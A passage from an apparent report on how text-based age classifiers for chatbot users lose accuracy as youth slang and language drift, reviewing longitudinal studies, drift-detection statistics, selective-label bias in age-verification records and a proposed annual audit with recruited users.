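Replaced slang is the only pattern in the table that harms both minors and young adults.

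Real writing probably mixes these patterns. In a study of 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999, *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* attributed 54.7% of the variation that time could explain to the author's birth year and the rest to the year of publication. Writers changed during their careers, but much less as they got older. Novels are very different from chat messages, but the result suggests that if a classifier uses many cues, some would change between birth cohorts and others would change over time for writers of all ages.

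### Why overall accuracy can hide the harm

Suppose the service with the replaced slang has 10,000 users: 500 aged 13 to 17, 500 aged 18 to 22, and 9,000 who are older. In 2026, the classifier is right about 300 minors, 450 young adults and 8,100 older adults, so its overall accuracy is 88.5%. In 2030, it is right about 100 minors, 250 young adults and the same number of older adults, so its accuracy is 84.5%. Overall accuracy falls by only four percentage points, but missed minors double from 200 to 400 and misrouted young adults increase from 50 to 250.

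The total number of flags doesn't reveal this change, because the classifier flags 1,250 people in both years, with young adults replacing an equal number of minors it no longer catches. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano, 2026) describes a similar limit on what researchers can learn from how often a new word appears. Total counts can't show who has adopted the word, or whether many people use it occasionally or a few use it constantly. In a model of how words spread, fitted to counts from the Spanish-language press, quite different rates of adoption and abandonment produced almost the same curves.

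If a missed minor counts as nine units of harm and a misrouted adult as one, the total harm from the classifier's errors rises from 2,750 units in 2026 to 4,750 in 2030. Treating every user as an adult would cause 4,500 units, so by 2030 the service would do less harm by switching the classifier off.

A classifier's accuracy can improve even when it stops identifying minors. If everyone stopped using the word, the classifier would treat all users as adults, and its accuracy would rise from 88.5% to 95%, the share of users who are adults.

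## Measured performance of age classifiers over time

To measure how an age classifier goes out of date, researchers need writing from people of known age in several years, and few have had it. The most direct published test, *Diachronic degradation of language models* (Jaidka, Chhaya and Ungar, 2018), used tweets from 2011 to 2015, years before ChatGPT opened to the public.

### Five years of tweets from the same people

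The 554 users were American adults who had given their age and gender in an online survey and agreed to share their tweets. All had posted at least ten times in each of the five years, and together they wrote more than 13.5 million words. Their ages ranged from 14 to 41 in 2011 and from 18 to 45 in 2015.

The researchers measured how much of each person's writing belonged to each of 2,000 topics, which are groups of related words such as "send", "email", "message" and "contact". The topics came from an earlier analysis of about 18 million Facebook updates. The researchers then used linear regression to find the topic weights that best predicted age. They trained a separate model on each year's posts and tested each model on the posts from every year.

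Each model did best on posts from its own year. Older models tended to overestimate people's ages from later posts, and newer models tended to underestimate them from earlier posts. An existing model by Sap and colleagues, trained on a large dataset, also had a higher average error on the 2015 posts than on the 2011 ones, so the problem wasn't limited to models trained on a few hundred people.

On later posts, the 2011 model overestimated age most for users born from 1992 to 1997, who were 14 to 19 when the study period began and 18 to 23 when it ended. It consistently underestimated the ages of the oldest users.

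### How much of the error is drift

Some of this would happen even if language never changed. A regression model with weak evidence about someone's age minimizes its average error by guessing close to the average age, so it tends to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. For example, if the average user is 30 and the model's estimate always falls halfway between 30 and the person's true age, it will estimate that a 16-year-old is 23 and a 60-year-old is 45.

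| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Younger user | Aged 16, estimated 23 (7 years too old) | Aged 20, estimated 25 (5 years too old) |
| Older user | Aged 40, estimated 35 (5 years too young) | Aged 44, estimated 37 (7 years too young) |

The older user's error grows by two years although the language is the same. The real model increasingly underestimates the oldest users' ages, but this is therefore weak evidence of drift. By 2015, some of these users were also older than anyone in the 2011 training data.

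Shrinkage towards the average can't explain why the overestimates for the youngest users were largest in the later years, because the younger user's error in the example shrinks over time. It also can't explain why the models tended to overestimate ages from later posts. In the example, someone who was 30 in 2011 would get an estimate of 32 at the age of 34, so an old model should underestimate those ages. Jaidka and colleagues conclude that people's language was changing faster than their age. The topics of 25-year-olds' tweets in 2015 resembled those of people who were older than 25 in 2011.

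The same researchers trained models to predict gender, and these lost about 7% to 12% of their accuracy on posts from other years. Ageing is a less obvious explanation for this loss, because each user's recorded gender stayed the same. The link between topics and the people who wrote about them had changed.

Comparing people of the same age in different years also helps, since shrinkage should affect them about equally. For example, one can compare the 2011 model's errors for people who were 22 in 2011 with its errors for people who were 22 in 2012. Errors at a given age varied considerably from year to year among users in their late teens and early twenties, but little among those in their late thirties. Jaidka and colleagues take this as evidence that young people's language changes faster. But the groups were small. If the 554 users were spread evenly over the 28 birth years, each group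 would have about 20 people, and a few unusual writers could shift its average.

The 2011 baseline is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers call the 2011 model's test on 2011 posts "in-sample" but also describe holding out a tenth of the users for testing. If the test users were also in the training data, the measured errors for 2011 would be too low, and the apparent decline in performance after that year would be too large. This would not explain why errors kept growing between 2012 and 2015.

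An under-18 classifier that drifted in this way would err mostly by missing minors, because it would overestimate young people's ages. Generational change in slang would instead make young adults look too young. The study can't show how many minors a frozen classifier would miss, because nobody in the 2015 data was under 18. Everyone had to have posted in all five years, so no new 14-year-olds joined the sample after 2011. The list of topics was also fixed, and slang coined after the Facebook updates belonged to no topic, so the models couldn't use it.

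### Topics that reversed

Jaidka and colleagues also compared the weights in the 2011 and 2015 models, using only the 429 people aged 18 to 41. Topics about email, finding a place to stay, sleep and swearing predicted an older user in the 2011 model but a younger one in the 2015 model. Topics about software, meetings and business skills moved in the other direction.

The researchers suggest that young users kept some of their topics as they grew older, while older users took up newer ones. More topics reversed when the sample wasn't restricted by age, so part of the apparent change in language came from the sample getting older. The restriction may not have removed this effect completely, because if the 429 were the same people in both years, they were four years older in 2015.

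A topic's weight can reverse even if the topic hasn't moved from one age group to another, because each weight in a regression depends on the other topics in the model. "Meetings" could change from a sign of youth to a sign of age because the weight on a related topic, such as business skills, had changed. This can easily happen with 2,000 topics and 429 people. The researchers used feature selection to limit the problem, and they found similar results when they measured how much each topic contributed to the final predictions.

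If the reversals are real, relying on what people discuss instead of how they write is risky. The weight for finding somewhere to live reversed within four years, even though the topic looks like a life-stage cue, which should be more durable than slang. OpenAI lists general topics among its signals for age prediction. An explicit mention of a school timetable may be much more stable than a broad topic such as email or accommodation, but this study didn't test such mentions separately. Jaidka and colleagues say further work is needed to separate changes in language from changes in topics and trends.

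### Age or generation

Rosenthal and McKeown (2011) suspected that people who were at college when instant messaging and social networks became popular wrote differently from people slightly older. To test this, they sorted American bloggers on LiveJournal by birth year. For every year from 1975 to 1988, they trained a classifier to distinguish 1,500 bloggers born before that year from 1,500 born in or after it.

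Accuracy generally rose as the birth-year boundary moved later. The boundaries at 1977, 1979, 1982, 1983 and 1984 each gave significantly better results than all earlier ones. People born in those years were of college age when AOL Instant Messenger, blogs, text messaging, MySpace and Facebook appeared or became popular. With the best set of features, the classifier was about 80% accurate for the 1979 boundary and 82% for 1984, compared with 50% for guessing.

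These results don't show whether the classifier had learned to recognise a generation or an age, because the bloggers had all posted in 2009 or 2010. In 2010, a rule that identified people born before 1984 would have given the same answers as one that identified people over 26. By 2026, the first rule would identify only people over 42.

The match with new technology only weakly favours the generational explanation. The researchers tried 14 boundaries and considered several technologies that spread within a few years of one another, so some matches were likely. The bloggers born from 1982 to 1984 were also in their mid to late twenties when the data were collected, an age at which many people's work and home lives change. Repeating the test in 2015 would have helped settle the matter by showing whether the best boundaries stayed at the same birth years or the same ages.

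The classifier probably learned some of both. Slang, emoticons and acronyms alone gave only 61% accuracy for the 1979 boundary and 62% for 1984, while individual words gave 75% and 78%. The words most typical of particular age groups included "school" for younger bloggers and "house" for older ones. Even if the internet style of the time belonged to one generation, much of the classifier's accuracy came from other features of the text.

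LiveJournal's users had also become older. An early study found that 28.6% of its bloggers were aged 13 to 18, but by 2010 only about 7% were, while the share aged 31 to 36 had risen from 3.9% to 12.1%. When Rosenthal and McKeown tried to repeat an earlier study of blogs from 2004, they had too few teenagers and had to move each age group up by five years. Their accuracy was 67%, compared with 76% in the original study, but the difference doesn't measure decay because they trained a new classifier on fewer blogs from a different site. A frozen classifier would still have overestimated bloggers' chances of being teenagers by 2010, because teenagers' share had fallen.

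### How quickly other text classifiers decay

Researchers have tested classifiers for other tasks more often. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had decided whether to publish each comment, and the classifiers had to predict those decisions.

The researchers trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments and tested both on the same comments from the last eight months. The classifier trained only on earlier comments had an F1 score of 0.590, while the one trained on comments from the whole period scored 0.632. The overall gap was modest, but it grew from about 0.04 in November 2019 to about 0.10 in June 2020, when the classifier trained on earlier comments scored 0.473.

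The pandemic accounts for much of this. "Corona" appeared 3,019 times in the comments from March and April 2020, but the word was absent from the outdated classifier's training data. The classifier with newer training data also got worse, falling from 0.693 to 0.572 over the eight months. Only about a third of its training comments came from those months, so it was partly outdated too, although the later comments may also have been harder to classify.

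Justen and colleagues split the data into five blocks of four months, trained a classifier on each and tested it on all the others. The classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 on later comments, but little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, so comments from 2020 still contain many of the words of 2018. Teenagers' slang may not accumulate this way, because teenagers also drop old words. Jaidka and colleagues' age models made errors in both directions.

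Decay can be faster than this. Justen and colleagues cite an Italian study in which two hate speech classifiers lost 0.23 and 0.28 in F1 within six months. Decay can also be close to zero. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) found this in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, which tested ten language models on five Twitter tasks. For each task, they compared models trained only on older tweets with models trained on the same amount of data, including tweets from the test period.

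| Task | Training tweets | Test tweets | Average loss from using only older tweets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | September 2013 to early March 2015 | 4–14 March 2015 | 4.5 |
| Finding names of people, places and other things | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 2.4 |
| Deciding what a name refers to | February 2020 to August 2021 | August to November 2021 | 1.7 |
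| Identifying the topic | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 0.8 |
| Judging whether a tweet is positive or negative | February 2014 to December 2016 | January 2018 to January 2019 | −0.1 |

The loss had little to do with how much time had passed. Models that classify tweets as positive or negative performed no worse after a gap of at least a year, while hate speech detection suffered most on tweets from the following eleven days. Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute this to how much each task depends on particular names and events. The hate speech tweets came from searches for specific events, whereas a reader can usually tell that a tweet is positive without knowing whom it mentions. The share of hateful tweets had also changed, and when the researchers balanced hateful and non-hateful tweets, the average benefit of newer training data for hate speech detection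 fell from 5.2% to 3.1%.

An age classifier could fall anywhere in this range, depending on the cues it uses. Understanding "My mum took my phone away" requires no knowledge of current events, so a classifier that relies on such statements may lose accuracy as slowly as one that judges whether tweets are positive. A classifier that relies on the names of games, singers and memes that were popular with 15-year-olds in 2023 is more likely to lose accuracy as the tasks that depend on names do. Nobody seems to have measured the two kinds of age classifier side by side.

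Individual writers' styles also change over time. In authorship verification, a model decides whether the same person wrote two texts. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) reports that F1 for online reviews fell from 0.90 when the texts were less than a year apart to 0.69 when they were nine or ten years apart. It also found a large decline soon after the first year. An age classifier can still stay accurate if these changes reflect age-grading, in which each generation changes its language in the same way as it ages.

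### Language models and new slang

A large language model can estimate someone's age without labelled messages, but it learned slang from text written before its training cutoff. The ages it associates with a word like "rizz" can therefore also become outdated.

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, tested whether four models understood young people's expressions. Mehta was based at a middle school in California, and the study describes her as a member of Generation Alpha. The researchers collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos, then asked the models, 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators what each expression meant, how its meaning varied between platforms and whether it could be harmful.

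| | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models did about as well as the adults. Some phrases were difficult because they could be friendly or hostile. "Let him cook", for example, can encourage a player who is doing well or mock one who isn't, and the models often missed the mockery. The children had an advantage because the researchers marked the models' answers against interpretations that Generation Alpha users had validated. The models tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

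This study didn't test age inference, because its prompts stated that each expression came from Generation Alpha. Understanding a word and inferring its users' ages are different skills. A model could define "rizz" correctly but rely on outdated associations about who writes it, or correctly attribute an unfamiliar word to a teenager without being able to define it.

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) is a larger and more recent test, covering 21 models and 4,271 new Korean words, each with an estimated date of first use. Commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of the words that appeared before their training cutoffs and 11.1% of those that appeared afterwards. With one example sentence, these figures rose to 51.7% and 31.2%. When the models only had to choose which of four words fitted a sentence, they were right 91.1% and 83.3% of the time.

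A model's vocabulary can lag behind its training cutoff. In a closer look at five models, Kim and colleagues found that each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its cutoff year. A new word may appear in too few texts that year for a model to learn it. Searching the web reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Colloquial words were harder to define than institutional ones, partly because half of them were blends or abbreviations that leave out parts of the original words.

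These were new words of all kinds, including terms from the news, so the figures may not apply to teenagers' slang. But the figures suggest two ways a language model's age estimates could become outdated. The model may miss new slang entirely, or it may infer a word's meaning from the conversation but fail to link the word to the age group that uses it. The second problem would be harder to notice because the model's replies would seem up to date.

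New words can also change a model's judgement when they shouldn't. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent synonym. GPT-4o changed its answer about whether the sentence was hateful in 9.4% of cases, and six of the 20 models tested changed theirs more than 10% of the time. An age classifier would sometimes be right to change its answer, since word choice can be evidence of a writer's age, but the result is still a reason to check whether a single new word can move a user across the age threshold.

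The same study tested the models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, even though its training data extended to October 2023. Most of this drop may have occurred because hateful posts made up a smaller share of the later data, since F1 usually falls when a category becomes rarer. One small model hardly ever labelled anything hateful, and its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about half to about 30%. If GPT-4o had made errors at the same rates in 2022 as in 2017, that change alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.64. An age classifier's F1 could fall for the same reason on a service where minors had become a smaller share of users.

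### The missing test for language models

There is no known multi-year test of age inference by a large language model. Zhang and colleagues used synthetic dialogues and Lee used three exam answers, and neither collection shows how writing changes from year to year.

It is also uncertain how accurately language models can infer age from real chatbot conversations at any single date. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B people's ChatGPT histories with sensitive details removed. The model inferred their age brackets with an F1 of 0.51, weighted by bracket size. It did much better on gender (0.76) and country (0.86). The participants were mostly young and familiar with technology, and other models might do better or worse.

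The closest test across several periods concerns writers' native language rather than their age. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well models could identify the native language of people who wrote English research papers, from eight possibilities. After fine-tuning, Qwen3's score fell from 0.728 on the oldest papers to 0.633 on those from the era of language models, and Gemma 3's fell from 0.718 to 0.590. Much of the decline appeared in papers from 2016 to 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available. The further fall after that wasn't statistically significant.

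Native language is a useful comparison because, unlike age, it stays the same. A decline in accuracy can't come from the writers growing older, so it must come from changes in how they write, what they write about or who is writing. But research papers go through heavy editing, and better writing tools may remove the mistakes that reveal a native language, whereas teenagers have less reason to polish their messages to a chatbot.

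Developers can still use the older age studies to decide where to look for drift. Jaidka and colleagues found errors in opposite directions for younger and older people, which an average could hide. The study's models overestimated young people's ages, so it is risky to assume that outdated classifiers mainly mistake young adults for minors.

These studies don't show how quickly current products lose accuracy. Language models can use statements about school or parents that a list of 2,000 topics would not distinguish, and companies may combine text with other signals. Measuring the rate would require testing one unchanged model each year on new messages from people of known age, especially those from 13 to 22. Without such a test, no one can tell how much of the 0.92 F1 that Zhang and colleagues reported would remain after two or three years.

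## Detecting drift when few true ages are known

A company that runs an age classifier may have millions of recent messages but know few of their writers' true ages. It can detect some kinds of drift from the messages alone. But when new slang replaces old, the classifier misses more minors and misroutes more young adults, and checks based only on messages can fail completely to detect the change.

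### What can change

Let x be the evidence a classifier has about a person, such as the words in their messages, and y be whether the person is actually a minor or an adult. Three probabilities can change over time.

P(x) is how common each kind of evidence is among all users. If a new word for a phone charger catches on at every age at once, P(x) changes because more messages contain the word, but the people who write it are no more likely to be minors than anyone else.

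P(y) is the share of minors among users. It might fall from 20% to 10% because adults are joining the service faster than teenagers, even if nobody changes how they write.

P(y|x) is the probability that someone is a minor, given the evidence about them. It changes when teenagers who use a slang word keep using it as they grow up, so that the word suggests a 20-year-old instead of a 16-year-old.

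*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines "real" concept drift as a change in P(y|x). In its example, a reader looking for an apartment wants news about homes but not about holiday houses. Real drift occurs when the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, because this changes which articles are relevant. A new editor may change how the articles are written, and a crisis may change how many there are of each kind, but neither changes which articles are relevant to the reader.

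A change in one of the three probabilities can change another. In an earlier example, when minors fell from 20% to 10% of users, P(y|x), the chance that someone who used a marker was a minor, fell from 60% to 40%. Recall didn't change, because minors were writing as they always had. So if a growing share of flagged users are adults while the error rates for minors and for adults hold steady, the likely cause is a change in who uses the service.

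### A test that needs true ages

The Page–Hinkley test, which goes back to a 1954 paper by Page, is used to detect a rise in a classifier's errors. Suppose a company checks 100 minors of known age every month and counts how many the classifier misses. From each month's count, it subtracts the average of all the months so far and a small tolerance, δ, then adds the result to a running total. If the total climbs more than a threshold, λ, above its lowest point so far, the test raises an alarm.

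In the table, the classifier misses 12 minors a month for six months and then 20 a month. The tolerance is 1 and the threshold is 12.

| Month | Missed minors | Average so far | Added to the total | Running total | Height above lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 12.0 | −1.0 | −6.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 20 | 13.1 | 5.9 | −0.1 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 20 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.9 |
| 9 | 20 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 15.2 |

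The alarm comes in month 9, the third month of higher errors. A lower threshold would trigger it sooner but would also cause more false alarms, since chance alone typically moves a count like this by about three in either direction.

The test is much slower to detect gradual drift. If the count started at 12 and rose by 0.1 a month, the test would not raise an alarm until month 43, when the classifier was missing about 16 minors in 100. The average rises along with the errors, so each month looks only slightly worse than the months before it. The pandemic's effect on the newspaper comments that Justen and colleagues studied was sudden enough for this kind of test to detect. Comparing each year with a fixed first year may work better for slang that changes as cohorts grow up.

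### A test that needs only messages

The population stability index, or PSI, doesn't need true ages. Lenders use it to check whether the people now applying for loans resemble those in the data behind their scoring model. To apply it to messages, a company sorts its users into groups at two dates, such as those who write a certain word and those who don't. For each group it calculates

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

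and adds up the results. An index of zero means that the shares haven't changed. By the usual rule of thumb, given in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), 0.25 or more is a substantial change and anything below 0.1 is not. *Metric Hub* (2026), which collects data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2.

Suppose 1% of users wrote a new slang word last year and 20% write it this year, with the same increase at every age. The users who write it add 0.19 × ln(20), or 0.57, to the index, and everyone else adds 0.04. The total is 0.61, more than twice the level that counts as substantial. But the classifier was built before the word appeared and gives it no weight, so its errors do not change.

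Nearly all of the 0.61 comes from a group that started out tiny. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the same problem in lending, where a shift in one small group of borrowers can dominate the index and set off a false alarm.

The opposite failure, in which the index misses a real decline in accuracy, is more dangerous. In the earlier example of replaced slang, 35% of users aged 13 to 22 write the word in both 2026 and 2030, so the index is zero. Over the same period, recall falls from 60% to 20%, and by 2030 the classifier misroutes half of all young adults.

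A company could calculate the index from the classifier's scores instead of from words. That would prevent the false alarm, because the new word doesn't affect anyone's score. The index would still miss the replaced slang, because the classifier flags as many people in 2030 as it did in 2026.

The cut-offs also ignore the number of users and groups, a criticism that *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* reports. With ten groups and only 100 users at each date, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.18. With 100,000 users at each date, that average would be about 0.0002, so an index of 0.05 would be clear evidence of a change even though it is below the cut-offs.

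Without true ages, a better statistic can't detect a change in P(y|x), the probability of each age given a text. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested several measures that don't use true answers, and all of them showed exactly zero change when only P(y|x) changed. Collecting more messages doesn't solve this either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that extra data without true answers gives a more precise picture of P(x), the distribution of inputs, but can't reveal which answers go with which inputs unless one assumes something about the kind of change.

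Real slang rarely changes this neatly. The teenagers who don't take up the old word will probably have new words of their own, which would change P(x). A company watching for new words would then get an alarm, but it couldn't tell from the alarm whether the change was harmless, like the phone charger, or the start of a serious loss of recall.

### Estimating errors without true ages

Some recent methods try to estimate the errors themselves. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict how wrong the main model will be about each case. The method uses cases with known answers to choose a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones. Once the main model is in use, the method tracks the share of cases above the cut-off and raises an alarm if that share increases by more than chance and a set tolerance would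 allow.

The second model doesn't have to be very accurate. In tests with artificial changes to four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. In a harder test, the researchers trained a model on each US state's 2014 census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied it to data from other states and from later years, up to 2018. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

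Its guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases the second model wrongly marks as large errors do not become more common than they were in the original data. Amoukou and colleagues found that their realistic tests violated this assumption only slightly. With an age classifier, harmless new slang could violate it if the second model had learned to treat unfamiliar words as a sign of large errors.

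The method can miss a harmful change. In the replaced-slang example, with 500 minors and 500 young adults, 350 people write the word in 2026, and the classifier is wrong about the 50 who are adults, or 14%. Of the 650 who don't write it, the classifier is wrong about the 200 who are minors, or 31%. A second model trained that year would learn those two error rates. In 2030, 350 people again write the word, so the second model would again estimate 250 errors, but the classifier actually makes 650.

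A few true ages would expose the difference. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of true answers with many guessed ones, which can come from a language model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate for all users, using guessed ages + (true error rate − error rate using guessed ages) for users of known age.

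If the guessed ages implied an error rate of 25% in both groups, and the true rate among users of known age was 65%, the estimate would be 25% + (65% − 25%), or 65%. Bad guesses make the estimate less precise, so the company needs more true ages, but they don't bias it.

The method limits the risk of false alarms without assuming anything about how the data have changed or how good the guesses are, but it needs true answers for a random sample of current cases in every period. Zhang, Cai and colleagues tried it on image classification, language-model monitoring and telecommunications, where such samples are much easier to get than they would be for chatbot users' ages.

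An age monitor would also need a suitable definition of error. The method allows any score from 0 to 1, so a company that considers missing a minor nine times worse than misrouting an adult could score each missed minor as 1 and each misrouted adult as 1/9. The alarm may come late because it depends on the average error since monitoring began. If the error rate climbs steadily from 12% to 20%, that average is only 16% when the rate reaches 20%.

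### Why verification records mislead

Age checks produce true ages, but not for a random sample of users, because adults mistaken for minors have a reason to verify their age and minors mistaken for adults don't. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's account settings don't show the option to verify to users it already identifies as adults.

On the imaginary service with 100 minors and 900 adults, the classifier flags 88 of the minors and 45 of the adults. Suppose 30 of those adults verify their age, and 8 of the flagged minors try to pass as adults and fail. The company now knows 38 true ages, all from flagged users. Measured recall is 100% (8 of 8 known minors), and it would still be 100% if the classifier missed half of all minors. Measured precision is 21% (8 of 38), far below the true precision of 66% (88 of all 133 flagged users).

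Researchers call true answers "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which cases have them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge released them. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. Doctors choose which patients get the definitive test for a disease, so studies that include only those patients can misjudge how well an earlier test works. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this work to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

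Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection by giving more weight to the kinds of people who seldom receive labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that this doesn't work if selection also depends on something nobody recorded. A chatbot company doesn't know, for example, which users own a passport or have lied about their age. And if no missed minors verify their age, there is nobody to give more weight to.

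OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age, which distorts the records in another way. After 30 of the 45 misrouted adults verify, the classifier still scores 870 adults and misroutes 15 of them. The error rate among the adults it still scores has fallen from 5% to 1.7%, but the classifier will still misroute 5% of new adults.

OpenAI could keep predicting the ages of users who have verified theirs, without using the predictions to decide which rules apply to them. It could then check its predictions against the known ages of many adults, though adults it had once mistaken for minors would be overrepresented. It would also need these users' permission, because it offers verification to people who don't want it to predict their age.

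Teenagers who give their real age at sign-up are another possible source of known ages. A company could hide their stated ages from the classifier and count how many of them it flags as minors. But the classifier is mainly meant to find minors who gave a false age, and they may write differently from the honest ones. The honest teenagers also use the teen version, whose homework prompts may affect what they write.

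### An audit with recruited users

A more reliable check would use people recruited for the purpose. No chatbot company appears to have published one, but the methods above suggest how it could work.

An outside auditor would invite a random sample of account holders, including people registered as adults. It would also recruit chatbot users through schools and household surveys, because a 14-year-old with a false date of birth may well ignore an invitation that comes through the account. Each participant would agree to the scoring and prove their age to the auditor, which would also get a parent's consent where the law or research rules require it. Requiring parental consent could make recall look better than it is, because teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents won't take part, and they may be the ones who have tried hardest to look like adults.

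The company would score the participants with the live system and all its usual signals. It would have to keep the proof of age from reaching the account, or age prediction would stop. Recording the scores one week and one month after sign-up would also show how long the system takes to find a minor.

After recording those scores, the company should move any missed minors to the teen version. Leaving a known 13-year-old on the adult version for a measurement would be hard to justify. The company could keep scoring that person's messages without acting on the result, though being on the teen version might change how they write.

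Every year, the auditor would recruit new people of each age from 13 to 22, plus a sample of older adults, and score the earlier participants again. Comparing the 17-year-olds of 2027 with those of 2026 (a trend study) shows whether the classifier has drifted. Following people born in 2009 as they turn 18, 19 and 20 (a panel study) shows whether they keep the habits that once correctly marked them as minors. The auditor should score everyone in the same month each year, because homework and hours of use depend on the school calendar.

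The results should give the share of minors missed at each age from 13 to 17, and the share of adults misrouted at each age from 18 to 22. Averages over wider age ranges could hide a rise in errors near 18.

The number of participants depends on how small a change the auditor wants to detect. To compare recall in two years, p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, the auditor needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

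minors in each year. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 88% to 80%, n is about 330.

If the auditor could treat the original 88% as exact, about 150 verified minors in the later year would be enough. If both years' figures were estimated from 150 minors each, the chance of detecting the fall would be slightly under half. The 88% implied for OpenAI's system shouldn't be treated as exact, because Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, repeats the Wall Street Journal's 12% figure for missed minors without saying how many minors it was based on.

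Smaller changes take far more people to detect. Detecting a fall from 88% to 86% would take about 4,400 minors in each year. Detecting a rise in the misrouting of adults from 5% to 10% would take about 435 adults.

These numbers apply separately to each age where the auditor wants a firm answer. If 330 minors are spread evenly over five ages, each age has only 66, and a recall of 88% at one age has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The auditor would need around 3,800 participants a year to have enough people at all ten ages from 13 to 22. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would also have a 40% chance of producing at least one. The auditor could choose a few comparisons in advance, such as recall at 17 and misrouting at 18, and treat the others as leads to follow up.

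### Finding the cause of a change

Even a well-measured rise in errors may have nothing to do with language. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Its records might show less listening because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a fault has stopped the system from matching some users to their activity. The records can look the same, but the service may need to retrain the model in the first case and repair the data in the second. When the researchers applied methods that assumed the wrong cause of the change, their estimates of the model's performance became less accurate.

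The audit's participants make it possible to test several explanations for a change in an age classifier's errors.

| Possible cause | What to compare | What to expect if it is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced model | Old and new classifiers on the same stored messages | The two make different errors |
| Changed mix of ages | Errors at each single year of age | Overall errors change, but errors at each age don't |
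| Product change | People of the same age with and without the new feature | Errors differ between them |
| AI-assisted rewriting | The same people's messages with and without it | Errors return to their earlier level without it |
| Generational change | One frozen classifier on the same ages and the same birth years | Scores change at a given age but stay about the same for a given birth year |

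A change in the classifier is the easiest cause to check. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing language models' brand recommendations, records the model's name, version date and access point with every query, so that researchers can estimate the effect of a supplier's change. An age audit should do the same, since a supplier can replace a model without warning, as happened in the tests of children's speech. The audit should also keep a frozen copy of the classifier, because only that copy would show how much the language had changed. OpenAI refines its model continuously, so its live recall could stay at 88% while the language drifted, if the updates kept pace.

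A change in the mix of ages can lower recall even if the classifier is as good as before at each age. The earlier classifier that caught 98% of 13-year-olds and 78% of 17-year-olds had a recall of 88% with equal numbers of each. If 17-year-olds become 70% of the group, recall falls to 84%. Recalculating the later figure with the original mix brings it back to 88%. Recalculating doesn't help if the kind of 17-year-old using the service has changed. The returning participants help with this because they are the same people each year.

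The effect of a product change is easiest to measure if the company introduces it gradually. For example, ChatGPT for Teens wasn't due to be fully available in Australia until three weeks after its August launch. An audit running then could have checked whether teenagers' scores changed elsewhere before they changed in Australia. But three weeks is short, and many schools in the northern hemisphere go back at about that time, which could also change scores. Giving a new feature to a random half of the participants first would be a fairer test.

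AI-assisted rewriting, like the streaming service's data fault, can change the text the classifier receives even when the user's own writing has not changed. A writing tool might remove a 15-year-old's slang or spelling mistakes before the message reaches the classifier. There appears to be no published measurement of how much this affects age estimates. With participants' permission, an auditor could save messages before and after rewriting and run the classifier on both. Asking people to switch the tool off for a week would be simpler but less reliable, since they might write more carefully without it.

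If errors at a given age still change after these checks, language or the topics people discuss have probably changed. If scores stay the same for each birth year but new 16-year-olds score differently from earlier ones, that suggests generational change. It doesn't prove it, because an effect of ageing could cancel out an equal change in everyone's language. If the frozen classifier starts to flag 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds as well, adults of all ages have probably picked up the words it relies on.

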